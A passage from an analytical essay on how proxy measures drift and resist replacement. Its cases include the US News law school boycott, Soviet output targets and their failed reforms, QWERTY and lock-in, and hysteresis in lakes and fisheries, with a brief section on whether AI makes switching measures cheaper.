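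Counting fellowships in full could also invite gaming. A school with a class of 200 could raise its employment rate by five points by giving ten jobless graduates a $60,000 fellowship each. The rate would rise whether or not the work was useful, and rich schools could more easily afford the $600,000. The new weights also did not end the competition for high test scores, because students who do well on the LSAT are somewhat more likely to pass the bar exam, which now counts for a quarter of the ranking.

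Some readers think the revised ranking is worse. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, argues that the old one gave applicants a crude but useful guide to which groups of schools were better, when their main alternative was the schools' own marketing. The same site, in TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke* (2025), blames the boycott and the changes US News made in response for ruining that guide. This criticism assumes that the old order was roughly right. Its stability doesn't show that it was, since a ranking that depends heavily on reputation can stay stable simply because deans remember last year's list.

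US News still ranked medical schools in 2023, and Harvard kept first place for research. The following year, US News replaced the numbered ranks with four broad tiers and left many of the boycotting schools unranked. Medical schools have no equivalent of the ABA's detailed public disclosures, which probably made it harder for US News to replace the data they withheld.

### The readers who stayed

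Muller asked in *What does the endgame look like for law schools refusing to participate* (Excess of Democracy, 2022) what schools could achieve by refusing to cooperate if the ranking went on without them. The 2023 edition provided a partial answer, since it ranked Yale first for the 34th year in a row, now tied with Stanford, even though both schools had stopped participating.

The boycotting schools kept trying to do well in the rankings. In Above the Law's *Law School Rankings ‘Boycott’ Seems Like… Not So Much A Boycott* (2022), Muller complained that they sent promotional material to potential voters in the reputation surveys, including him, even after announcing that they were out. When US News previewed the new ranks in April 2023, it received so many inquiries that it took the ranks down and delayed publication until May. Some of the interest came from schools that had declined to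 participate, according to BestColleges' *U.S. News Releases Law and Medical School Rankings After Delays, Controversy*. This behavior shows that the schools still had something at stake in the rankings.

Schools that boycotted the rankings lost little. US News threw out the ratings they gave other schools in its survey of deans and professors. Their own scores in the survey fell by 0.043 points on average, compared with less than 0.01 for schools that stayed. But these small losses also reflect how little had changed, since schools could refuse to fill in the form and still keep the benefits of a high rank.

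Applicants had less reason to stop using the rankings. Bloomberg Government's *Law School Boycott of U.S. News Ranking Is a Big Nothing Burger* cites a 2021 Bloomberg Law survey in which half of respondents said rank was a factor in choosing a law school. Someone about to borrow $150,000 wants to compare schools, and may care about rank simply because employers do. Yale promised to publish its own data for applicants, but data that a school selects about itself is not an independent measure.

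Exit usually puts pressure on an organization by taking away something it needs, as when customers leave a bank. US News needed readers much more than it needed the schools' forms, because the ABA's disclosure rules supplied most of the data. Those rules protect applicants from schools that exaggerate their results, but they also let anyone rank a school without its consent. The schools had enough leverage to get the proxy partly replaced, but not to remove the stakes attached to rank. Applicants and employers would have had to stop caring about a school's rank, or at least about small differences in it. In December 2025, three years after the boycott began, Muller was projecting the ranks for spring 2026.

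### Whether aid went back to need

Gerken and Harvard also wanted schools to give aid to students who needed it, admit promising people from poor families, and support public-interest careers. No study seems to have established whether law schools did more of this after 2023. The new weights cut the direct reward for high grades and test scores by more than half, which should have made need-based aid less damaging to a school's rank. But a school could still lose high scorers if it stopped offering them scholarships while its rivals continued, and high scores attract applicants even without a ranking.

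Any effect of the boycott would be hard to isolate from other changes, such as the policies schools revised after the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in June 2023. The ABA's disclosures show how much scholarship money each school gives, but not whether students received it for their need or their scores. To find out whether the boycott helped poorer students, researchers would need that breakdown, along with students' family incomes, from before and after the formula changed. They could then test whether the share of aid based on need rose most at the schools that had tried hardest to raise their rank.

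## Failed reform from within: Soviet gross-output targets

Unlike law school deans, who had no authority over the US News formula, Soviet leaders had authority over almost every measure in their economy, because the state owned the factories, appointed the managers and set the targets. They knew that output targets led factories to produce the wrong things, and from 1957 they launched a new reform every six to eight years. Even so, output targets dominated Soviet industry from the start of the first five-year plan in 1928 until shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

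### Tons, square meters and rubles

The state planning committee, Gosplan, drew up a plan for the whole economy, and industrial ministries divided it into targets for individual factories. One factory's product was often another's raw material, so planners had to match quantities. A manager's most important target was therefore usually gross output, the total amount the factory produced, measured in physical units or in rubles. Managers' bonuses depended on reaching it.

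Gross output was a proxy for useful goods, and every unit of measurement left out something customers cared about. Suppose a mill has to produce 1,000 tons of sheet steel, and customers want sheets 1 millimeter thick. If the mill makes them 1.25 millimeters thick, it can meet its target while rolling only 80 percent of the area, and whatever customers build from the steel is heavier. If planners count square meters instead, the mill can save metal by making the sheets too thin.

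Counting in rubles encouraged factories to use costly materials, because the value of gross output included the value of the inputs. A factory that makes a coat from 70 rubles' worth of cloth and adds 30 rubles of labor and profit records 100 rubles of output. If it switches to cloth costing 100 rubles, it records 130 rubles without doing any more work.

Soviet enterprises met gross-output targets in wasteful ways. Nove, in *An Economic History of the USSR*, describes steel sheet that was too heavy because the plan was in tons, and accepting orders for thin sheet would have put the plan at risk. Trucks made useless journeys because their targets were in ton-kilometers. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained about heavy chandeliers, which factories made to meet targets in tons, and oversized sofas, which helped them meet targets in rubles. Nove calls such examples "semi-anecdotal",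 but they come from several industries, and some came from Khrushchev himself, who was then head of the government.

The most famous example, a factory that made one gigantic nail, is satire. Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, traced it to a cartoon in the Soviet humor magazine *Krokodil*, probably from 1954. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and his boss replies that the important thing is that they fulfilled the plan. In 1957 Newsweek reported that a factory on the Volga had made only small nails when planners counted them and only large ones when planners weighed them, but it may have been repeating a joke. A better-sourced case in the same discussion, from a book on Soviet planning, is a factory in Tambov that avoided switching to better chemical equipment because the new models were lighter and its target was in tons.

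The targets did increase production. Consumption per person was 1.6 times as high in 1980 as in 1960 (Hewett, 1984, *Soviet Central Planning*), so these problems don't mean that Soviet factories mostly produced junk. But the targets gave managers little reason to care whether the products suited the people who had to use them.

### Why managers hid what they could produce

Planners didn't know how much a factory could make, so they usually set its target by adding to the previous year's output. This created a ratchet, in which beating one year's target raised the next year's. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet managers who had left the country and found that they had protected themselves by keeping a "safety factor" of hidden capacity and spare materials.

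In a simplified example, a manager earns 300 rubles for meeting the target, plus 20 rubles for each unit above it, and nothing for falling short. Each new target is the factory's highest output so far. The factory could make 120 units in the first year, but material shortages would limit it to 115 in later years.

| Year | Target, full effort | Output | Bonus | Target, holding back | Output | Bonus |
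|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 700 | 100 | 102 | 340 |
| 2 | 120 | 115 | 0 | 102 | 104 | 340 |
| 3 | 120 | 115 | 0 | 104 | 106 | 340 |
| 4 | 120 | 115 | 0 | 106 | 108 | 340 |
| 5 | 120 | 115 | 0 | 108 | 110 | 340 |
| Total | | 580 | 700 | | 530 | 1,700 |

The cautious manager earns more than twice as much and produces 50 fewer units. She also meets her target every year, so her superiors think the factory is doing well and never learn what it could have made.

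Managers who fell short could also report output that didn't exist. *Forging Success* (2009), a study of false accounting by Soviet managers between 1943 and 1962, quotes a speaker who called the practice a system that had survived "decades of monitoring". He added that prosecutions were rare and that enforcement concentrated on petty targets.

### An open secret

Officials allowed public discussion of the problem. *Krokodil* published its cartoon under state censorship, and Holzman (1982) notes that Khrushchev let the controlled press carry a debate about possible reforms. In 1962 the newspaper *Pravda* printed a proposal by Evsei Liberman, an economist from Kharkov, to reward factories for profitability. Twenty years later Yuri Andropov, the new party leader, told the Central Committee that the economy had many pressing problems and that he had no ready prescriptions for them.

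Hewett found that the complaints of the 1980s closely matched those of the 1960s. Factories were still ignoring customers, making outdated goods and accepting very high costs to fulfill their plans. Public debate was limited, since criticizing a target was much safer than questioning state ownership or the party's rule. But the leaders had recognized the proxy's failure about thirty years before it disappeared.

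### The 1965 reform

In 1957 Khrushchev tried changing who gave the orders by replacing most of the industrial ministries with regional councils. His successors restored the ministries in 1965 and also changed the proxy, in a reform named after the premier, Alexei Kosygin. Sales and profit replaced gross output as the main measures of a factory's success, so goods sitting unsold in a warehouse no longer counted. Factories had fewer mandatory targets and could keep part of their profit to reward workers and expand.

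Growth picked up at first, but the new measures had serious faults. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described planned economies as suffering from chronic shortage, in which buyers took almost anything they could get, so a sale didn't show that the buyer was satisfied. Profit was misleading too, because officials based prices on production costs. With a 10 percent markup, a factory would earn 10 rubles on a product that cost 100 rubles to make and 15 on one that cost 150, so it had a reason to design the more expensive product. Losses did little to discourage waste, since the state usually rescued unprofitable enterprises. Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint".

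The ministries then took back the powers they had lost. Hewett explains that the government still judged each ministry by what its factories produced, including their output of major products. If a factory raised its profit by making fewer tons of a major product, its ministry would take the blame. The ministries could fire managers, control their bonuses and withhold favors, so they could enforce targets that no longer appeared in the official plan. By the early 1970s they had also reversed the cut in obligatory targets.

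The reformers had changed the proxy used to judge factories but not the one used to judge the people who supervised them. A hospital that stopped judging its nurses by waiting times would have the same problem if the government still judged the hospital by them.

### Adjusting the proxy again

In 1973 the government tried to move decisions from the ministries to "production associations", groups of factories under joint management. The ministries resisted from the start, and Hewett thought the result was little more than a merger on paper.

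A decree in July 1979 introduced a more sophisticated measure, normative net output, which counted only the labor and profit that officials thought a product should require and left out materials. The coat factory in the earlier example would record 30 rubles per coat whichever cloth it used. This removed the reward for expensive materials, but officials had to set a norm for every product, and any error created a new way to raise the score. Suppose one coat has a norm of 30 rubles and takes five hours to make, while another has a norm of 40 rubles and takes eight. The first scores 6 rubles an hour and the second only 5, so a manager short of workers would prefer to make the first, even if customers wanted the second.

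The government never fully carried out the decree, and even the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained about slow progress. Hewett calls the decree "virtually stillborn". The ministries again kept control of their factories.

In 1979 the economist Gertrude Schroeder called this history a "treadmill of reforms". Berliner later wrote that reform had become routine, and Hewett observed that a new package appeared every five or six years, around the time officials prepared the next five-year plan.

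### Why partial repairs did not last

Hewett argued that output targets, central control, state ownership and prices that carried little information all supported one another, which made it hard to change one without the rest. For example, if a factory gained the freedom to choose its products while prices still reflected only costs, it would make whatever was profitable at those prices, which might not be what people needed. Officials would then blame the shortages on the factory's freedom and take that freedom away.

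In a 1983 paper from Novosibirsk, the sociologist Tatyana Zaslavskaya had made a similar diagnosis, warning that the existing system could "reject" better arrangements introduced piecemeal. Hewett knew of no speech in which a Soviet leader said anything comparable. He thought the leaders sincerely wanted change but underestimated how much they would have to do at once, and gave way when reform became difficult.

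Much of the resistance came after a reform had officially begun. Managers supported its general principles, then argued that their own factory needed an exception, usually to keep a subsidy. Hewett called this the "battle over exceptions". Many of these requests were reasonable, since a factory might have machinery and skills that were useless without planning. But if most factories kept their subsidies, the reform changed very little.

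Ordinary people had mixed interests too. A worker might have wanted better shoes in the shops, but a reform thorough enough to provide them would have threatened her secure job and stable prices. A manager used to answering to superiors he knew would have had to satisfy thousands of unfamiliar customers. Hewett had almost no direct evidence of public opinion, so he inferred these attitudes from common sense and Hungary's experience.

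Leaders could also put off reform by sending more resources wherever production was falling behind. When the oil industry ran into trouble in the mid-1970s, they diverted large amounts of labor and equipment to it from the rest of the economy. Oil output held up, but at great expense. The added resources hid the underlying fault, as the extra heat did in Bainbridge's leaking tank.

### The 1987 enterprise law

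Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in 1985, went further than his predecessors. The Law on State Enterprise, passed in 1987, replaced binding output plans with guidelines. The state would place orders for the goods it considered essential, and enterprises would arrange the rest of their business through contracts. Enterprises also had to cover their own costs, and workers gained a say in choosing their managers.

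Gosplan and the ministries used the new "state orders" to restore the old plan under another name. In 1988 these orders covered most industrial output. Officials still set most prices, and the ministries still controlled many of the supplies that factories needed, so few managers could risk refusing an order.

Enterprises took advantage of the freedom they did gain. They could replace cheap goods with more expensive versions, which raised their revenue without giving customers more. Managers who needed their workers' votes had a reason to grant generous raises, and wages grew faster than output. People had more money but little extra to spend it on, so shortages worsened. The government had weakened the old controls before markets existed to replace them.

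### Growth figures that nobody could check

Soviet reformers had little independent evidence to draw on. In a market economy, a falling price or a bankrupt company can show that people don't want a product, but Soviet prices didn't respond to demand and failing enterprises rarely closed. National statistics combined reports from enterprises that had reasons to exaggerate. The government also withheld figures it disliked. According to *Cooking the Soviet Books* (Los Angeles Times, March 1987), it stopped publishing life expectancy for a few years because the comparison with the West was embarrassing.

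A prominent public challenge from inside the country came only in February of that year. In the literary magazine *Novy Mir*, the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin argued that Soviet national income had grown six- or sevenfold between 1928 and 1985, while the official figure was about ninetyfold. Their estimate implies average growth of about 3.3 percent a year, compared with 8.2 percent for the official figure.

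Hidden inflation explained much of the gap. Suppose a factory replaces a 100-ruble machine with a model that is 10 percent better and costs 150 rubles. If statisticians treat the whole price increase as an improvement, they record 50 percent growth when real growth is only 10 percent. Khanin tried to avoid this problem by relying more on physical quantities.

His own estimates are also open to doubt. The magazine article gave too little detail for readers to reproduce his calculations. American estimates, though far below the official ones, showed faster growth than his. Critics also questioned whether an economy as weak as he described could have won the Second World War. In *Whether soviet economy needs to be protected by the crafty figures?* (2016), Khanin replied that his figures were consistent with the wartime victory and the strong growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Despite these doubts,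 the official total was almost certainly much too high.

Outsiders had known this for decades. American economists began reconstructing Soviet national income as private research, and the CIA later took over the work. But the Los Angeles Times reports that even Western experts had generally considered Soviet economic statistics accurate until specialists including Hewett found signs of outright falsification, for example in retail trade figures. The main independent measure also came from a hostile foreign government, which had no authority over Soviet factories and whose estimates Soviet officials could easily dismiss as biased.

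### Collapse as a form of reversal

This history supports the pessimists on one important point. People can understand that a proxy has failed, discuss it in the press and repeatedly try to replace it, yet still not get rid of it. Soviet leaders launched reforms in 1957, 1965, 1973, 1979 and 1987, so the time between reforms, T in the small model, averaged 7.5 years. If the gap grows by one point a year, its size just before each reform settles at 15 points when each reform removes half of it, but at 150 when each removes only a twentieth. Frequent reforms are therefore poor evidence that a society is correcting its mistakes.

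But the system collapsed in 1991. Seven years earlier, Hewett had thought it could plausibly survive until 2000 without significant change, because it had already outlasted so many reforms. A long record of failed reforms can't prove that a state of affairs is permanent, even when a careful expert finds the record convincing.

The collapse is weaker support for optimism than it may seem. Some economists think the planned economy, despite its poor performance, was stable enough to have lasted much longer if Gorbachev had left it alone. On this view, it ended because he attempted risky reforms, partly in response to the greater success of market economies, and lost control of the result. Nationalism in the Soviet republics, military spending and a fall in oil prices also contributed, so the failure of the targets can't by itself explain the collapse.

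In January 1992 Russia freed most prices, and enterprises increasingly had to find customers instead of fulfilling a plan. Revenue and profit replaced gross output as the measures that mattered to enterprises. These are also imperfect proxies, but they depend more on what people will pay for. Recovering the goal, a better life for ordinary people, took much longer. Russia's measured output fell by around 40 percent between 1990 and 1998 and did not return to its 1990 level until about 2007. Some of the lost output had been goods that nobody wanted, so the fall overstates the harm. But male life expectancy also dropped by about six years between 1990 and 1994, and the people who died in those years did not benefit from the later recovery.

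Poland's economy began growing again in 1992, so leaving central planning did not have to do as much damage as it did in Russia. Still, the Soviet case is hard to reconcile with the claim that proxy drift is an ordinary problem that institutions fix as they go. It better fits the weaker claim that even a deeply entrenched proxy can eventually be abandoned. It is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere, because Soviet leaders faced no competitive elections and the targets were only one part of a much larger system.

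Russia's reformers could also copy accounting rules, banking laws and ways of setting prices from countries that had never adopted central planning, and hire advisers who had used them. If every country had spent those sixty years pursuing gross output, the reformers would have had to invent these themselves.

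## Increasing returns and the cost of switching

A single Soviet factory couldn't easily stop counting gross output, because its suppliers, customers and ministry all used the same plan. Something similar can happen without a planner. If a product or a measure becomes more useful as more people adopt it, each user has a reason to keep using what everyone else uses, even if they would all prefer something else. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, and they have argued since the 1980s about how often it keeps people from switching to something they would prefer.

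### How luck can decide the outcome

Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the standard model. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Each newcomer takes whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

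Suppose each user values their favorite of two technologies, A and B, 10 units more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 units to a technology's value. Someone who prefers B will still choose A once A leads by more than 20 adopters, since a lead of 21 is worth 10.5 units. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. The same happens with B if it gets 21 adopters ahead first.

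Until then, the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, with equal probability. One technology wins after 441 arrivals on average, and it doesn't have to be the better one. If A gets 7 ahead, its chance of winning rises from a half to two thirds.

Early luck matters much less when a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. New adopters then tend to choose whichever of two competing technologies is behind, and both survive.

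*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) suggests that in real cases people usually adopt a technology because it suits their circumstances, and by the time those circumstances change, they and their equipment have adapted to it. Many proxies fit this description, because they tracked their goals reasonably well when institutions adopted them.

### Why nobody moves first

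Users in Arthur's example never switch. Suppose instead that 100 people can switch and all currently use A. Each gains 0.5 units from every other user, or 49.5 in total. B then improves until everyone, whatever they first preferred, would find it 15 units better than A if both had the same number of users. Anyone who switches alone gains 15 units but loses 49.5. If all 100 switched together, each would be 15 units better off.

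The users don't all have to switch at once. After 35 have switched, each remaining user does better by following them. But until others follow, each of the first 35 is 17.5 units worse off than before, so a reformer has to persuade or compensate about a third of the users for a while. Paying one user 10 units to switch would achieve nothing. Arthur similarly warned that small subsidies don't revive a technology that has lost, while large ones may drive out the winner.

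### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous alleged case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains that the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error to stop its moving parts from jamming. By the mid-1890s better machines had made this arrangement unnecessary, but manufacturers were settling on QWERTY anyway.

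David gives three reasons. A typewriter was worth more to an employer who could find typists trained on its layout. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists learned QWERTY, which made the whole system cheaper to use. Manufacturers could also change their keyboards cheaply, but typists couldn't easily learn a new layout, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

In 1936 August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival to the QWERTY keyboard layout. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to it gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. If those results were right, typists and their employers were missing a large benefit by staying with QWERTY.

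*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, discusses a Navy study that compared 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout with 18 who had more training on QWERTY. The Navy calculated the two groups' starting speeds differently, which cut the measured improvement on QWERTY by almost half. According to a later researcher, Dvorak ran the experiment himself, and he had a financial interest in the result.

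That researcher, Earle Strong, carried out a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill and improved more slowly.

Strong's test is good evidence against retraining working typists, but weaker evidence about what beginners should learn. If Dvorak's layout is 5 percent faster (ergonomic studies found differences of only a few percentage points), a typist who spends 100 hours retraining would need about 2,000 hours of typing to recover that time. A beginner doesn't have to retrain, but may struggle to find an employer with a Dvorak machine.

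Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that computer users need little besides retraining to change their keyboard layout, yet few do. This is consistent with David's view that retraining was the main obstacle. But his case for a large, avoidable loss depended heavily on the Navy study and is hard to defend without it.

Later work separates the role of chance in QWERTY's design from the quality of that design. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, finds strong support for the claim that particular historical circumstances shaped QWERTY. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Both can be true, since accidents can still produce a good keyboard. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment by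 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no cases of people staying with an inferior product, although the participants had not spent years building careers around one of the products.

### Three degrees of path dependence

"Path dependence" means that earlier events, even minor ones, affect people's later choices. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of it in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. The table applies each degree to a hospital measure.

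| Degree | Definition | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects but causes no loss | Two measures were equally good, and officials happened to choose one |
| Second | The choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time | The measure stopped tracking good care after an unforeseeable change in medicine |
| Third | People know of a feasible alternative that is worth its cost, but don't choose it | Every hospital would gain from a better measure, but each waits for the others |

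Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a real economic failure, because only then could people have done better with what they knew. They treat the cost of organizing a change as a cost like any other. If getting 100 users to switch together would cost more than the users would gain in total, it is not an error for them to stay with what they have.

This is a sensible test of whether a market has failed, but it doesn't settle whether a drift is reversible. A society could remain stuck with a harmful measure for generations because the burden of switching outweighed the benefit, and this would not count as a failure under the test.

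They expect the third degree to be rare because someone can usually profit by ending it. In one example, two towns compete for 100 firms that benefit from being near each other. Someone who owned all the land in the worse town could afford to spend up to 1,450 units on attracting firms, but the owner of the better town could spend 2,090 and recover the money through rent. The better town can therefore win even if the worse one has a natural advantage in attracting the first firms.

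This solution requires an owner, but nobody owns accurate crime statistics or a sound understanding of what students have learned, so nobody can charge everyone who would benefit from a better measure. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves say that claims of harmful lock-in lack empirical support in private markets, and that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

### How a measure becomes part of an institution

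Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, applies Arthur's four sources of increasing returns to political institutions: high set-up costs, learning, coordination, and expectations that adapt to what others seem likely to do. All four could protect a national measure of hospital waiting times.

The set-up costs include software that records each patient's arrival time and contracts that pay clinics for shorter waits. Even a manager who ignores money already spent has a reason to keep the old software, because it is cheap to run and a replacement would need a new budget. Staff have also learned which changes shorten waits, and auditors have learned how people cheat, and both would have to start again under a new measure.

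Coordination matters because regulators and insurers compare hospitals. A hospital that reported only how well its patients recovered might have a better measure, but nobody could compare it with the rest. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, likens an organization's channels and codes for sharing information to long-lasting physical equipment. Changing the code also means new records can't be compared with past ones, so officials may be unable to tell whether waits are getting longer.

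Young managers study what they think employers will reward, and software companies build products for the measure they expect to last. Their choices give everyone else more reason to expect the same. The people with authority to replace the measure may owe their own promotions to it.

Contracts can block a change that everyone wants. In the earlier example, 35 of the 100 users have to move before the rest will follow. If all 100 have ten-year contracts that specify A, and ten contracts expire each year, only ten users are free to move at a time, and each of them does better by renewing. If every contract ended on the same day, enough users could move together.

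Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this kind of self-reinforcement. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes his four reasons: politics depends on collective action, institutions are dense, people can use political authority to increase their advantage over others, and politics is complex and opaque. Dissatisfied residents can't switch police forces the way customers switch products, and voters may not know which policy caused a bad result. Pierson adds that elections encourage politicians to think short-term, and that people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change. He concludes that some courses of action can be "almost impossible to reverse".

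His argument explains why political errors might last longer than commercial ones, but governments can order everyone to switch on the same day, which companies usually cannot do.

### How people have escaped

Buyers can abandon an early leader without any such order, as they did with video recorders. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the United States for nearly two years before VHS machines went on sale there in 1977. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling it by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis credit VHS's longer recording time and the efforts of the format's owners to recruit other manufacturers. It also helped that few households had yet bought a recorder, so most buyers had no old tapes to give up.

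Compatibility makes switching easier when people have already invested in the old standard. Reason notes that users could move from the DOS operating system to Windows and keep their computers, while moving to Apple's Macintosh meant buying a new one. In the example with 100 users, suppose a translator let someone on B keep 70 percent of the benefit of being connected to everyone on A. That person would lose slightly less than 15 units by leaving A, so the improvement in B would be enough to make even a lone user switch.

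Drivers can't switch to the other side of the road one at a time, because no translator can make the two conventions compatible. Arthur used this example to show that inducements to individual drivers would probably fail. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 percent of Swedish voters opposed changing from driving on the left to driving on the right. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, and the whole country switched at 5 a.m. on September 3, 1967. Sweden's neighbors already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. The mandate and common date solved the coordination problem, and years of notice gave officials time to prepare the roads.

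In 1983, Arthur listed the American analog color television system as an example of lock-in. The United States replaced that system after more than half a century by requiring full-power stations to end analog broadcasts by June 12, 2009, and subsidizing converter boxes that made old sets compatible with digital broadcasts. By contrast, a 1975 law made the country's conversion to the metric system voluntary and set no deadline, and Americans still measure most distances in miles.

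Replacing a proxy is harder than changing sides of the road for two reasons. Swedish drivers could see at once whether everyone had switched, but it may take years to learn whether a new measure of care tracks patients' health. Some people also owe their good reputation to a proxy, whereas no driver owed one to driving on the left. A highly ranked law school, for example, might oppose replacing the rankings even if every other school agreed to the change.

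### Whether AI makes it cheaper to leave

AI could do much of the practical work of changing a measure, such as converting old records, rewriting software and drafting new contracts. It could also calculate the new measure for past years, so that officials could still follow long-term trends.

Suppose that each of the 100 users also loses 20 units to conversion work when switching from A to B. If they all switched together, each would end up 5 units worse off. If AI cut the conversion loss to 5 units, each would gain 10 by switching together, but anyone who switched alone would still lose 39.5. Easier conversion can therefore make a joint switch worthwhile without making anyone willing to go first. AI that translated between the two measures would help more, because early switchers could still compare themselves with everyone else.

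Cheap conversion can also strengthen the dominant standard, as it did with typewriters. David explains that makers of rival machines could easily change their keyboards, so between 1895 and 1905 the main manufacturers began to offer QWERTY. Similarly, a hospital with its own careful way of tracking recovery might use AI to switch to the national waiting-time system at almost no cost. If many hospitals did this, officials who later wanted a better measure would have fewer working alternatives to copy.

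Dependence on AI could also make a measure harder to replace. If AI systems trained to shorten waits run a hospital's daily work, managers who choose a new measure have to retrain and test those systems, and may have no staff who can run the hospital in the meantime. A supplier that controls the records and the software can also charge more for helping a customer leave. Suppliers therefore have a reason to plan for lock-in, and the railways offer a precedent. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's history of track gauges, which concludes that the people involved understood increasing returns and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred.

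How much AI lowers the cost of switching depends on which costs are largest. If conversion work makes up 60 percent of the cost of a change and AI removes nine tenths of that work, the total falls by 54 percent. Most of the remaining cost comes from retraining people, judging whether the new measure is better, and winning over those who did well under the old one. AI might reduce these costs too, but only if people still understand the goal well enough to check its advice.

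## When removing the pressure does not restore what was lost

Switching costs explain why people stay with a bad measure, but a society that does switch may still not get back what it lost. Hysteresis, in which an effect outlasts its cause, can be mild. For example, police habits can outlast the crime targets that produced them, but they usually fade with time. Recovery is much harder if a system has two stable states, because it can stay in the worse one even after people undo whatever pushed it there. Ecologists have studied this problem for decades, and some researchers now think AI could cause it in human knowledge and skill.

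### Clear and cloudy lakes

Most shallow lakes naturally have clear water and plenty of underwater plants. When farms and towns add nutrients, the water may barely change for years, then suddenly turn cloudy with algae. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) explains that the plants help keep the water clear by holding down sediment and sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. Once the plants have gone, fish eat more of these animals and stir up mud as they feed. The water then stays too dark for the plants to return.

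Their simplest model of this process, with an exponent of 8 and every other constant set to 1, is

dx/dt = a − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸).

Here x is the level of nutrients in the water and a is the inflow from outside. The lake loses nutrients at a rate of x, and the last term is the rate at which it recycles them, which increases sharply as x approaches 1. The table shows where x settles as the inflow slowly rises from 0.38 to 0.67 and then slowly falls again.

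| Inflow | Nutrient level as inflow rises | Nutrient level as inflow falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 1.63 |
| 0.67 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The clear state vanishes when the inflow exceeds about 0.66. Increasing the inflow by only 3 percent, from 0.65 to 0.67, more than doubles the nutrient level, and reversing that increase lowers the level almost not at all. The lake clears only when the inflow drops below about 0.39, roughly 40 percent less than the level at which it turned cloudy.

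A single large push can restore a system when easing the pressure doesn't. At an inflow of 0.50, a lake's nutrient level drifts to 1.45 if it starts above 1 and to 0.50 if it starts below 1. If managers could get the level below 1 just once, it would then fall to 0.50 on its own. Scheffer and colleagues report that researchers have done something similar by temporarily removing most of the fish from whole lakes, which can clear the water permanently if nutrient levels aren't too high.

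All of this depends on how sharply recycling increases. If the exponent is 2 instead of 8, each inflow has only one stable nutrient level, so the lake recovers along the same path it declined. Deeper lakes may behave this way.

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands fits the theory well. Its underwater plants disappeared as phosphorus rose in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and returned only at much lower concentrations. But Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that alternative stable states had been easier to demonstrate in models than in nature. In 2023, Thomas Davidson and colleagues analyzed around 900 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found little sign of two distinct states. Hysteresis may therefore be less common than the theory suggests, even in shallow lakes, the textbook example.

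### Northern cod after 1992

The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador is a harsher example of removing the pressure too late. Fishing fleets caught more than 800,000 tonnes of northern cod in 1968. In the 1980s, government scientists estimated the size of the stock partly from the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Catch rates were a poor proxy because crews with better equipment could keep finding the remaining shoals while the total number of fish fell. Canada closed the commercial fishery in July 1992, which put around 30,000 people out of work. The government expected the closure to last two years, but the stock had not recovered by then.

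The moratorium lasted 32 years. Canada ended it in June 2024 with a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes, about 2 percent of the 1968 catch. Some of the apparent recovery came from a change in measurement. In 2023 scientists revised their assessment and lowered the level below which they considered the stock to be in serious danger. By the new standard, the stock had been out of serious danger since about 2016.

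It isn't clear that the cod had entered a second stable state. Their slow recovery may reflect continued small-scale fishing and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, which also collapsed in the early 1990s and remained scarce. Whatever the mechanism, the case shows that recovery can take decades after the main cause of a decline ends.

### A fine for late parents

Something similar can happen to people's willingness to cooperate. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centers where parents sometimes arrived late, forcing a teacher to stay after closing time. The study covered ten private centers in Haifa, Israel, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*. The researchers recorded lateness for four weeks, then had six centers charge a fine for 12 weeks while the other four did not.

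The fine was 10 shekels for arriving more than 10 minutes late, according to a summary by Zviran, an Israeli consulting firm. Each center had about eight late pickups a week at first, and about twice as many by the end of the fine period. The centers dropped the fine in week 17, but lateness did not fall.

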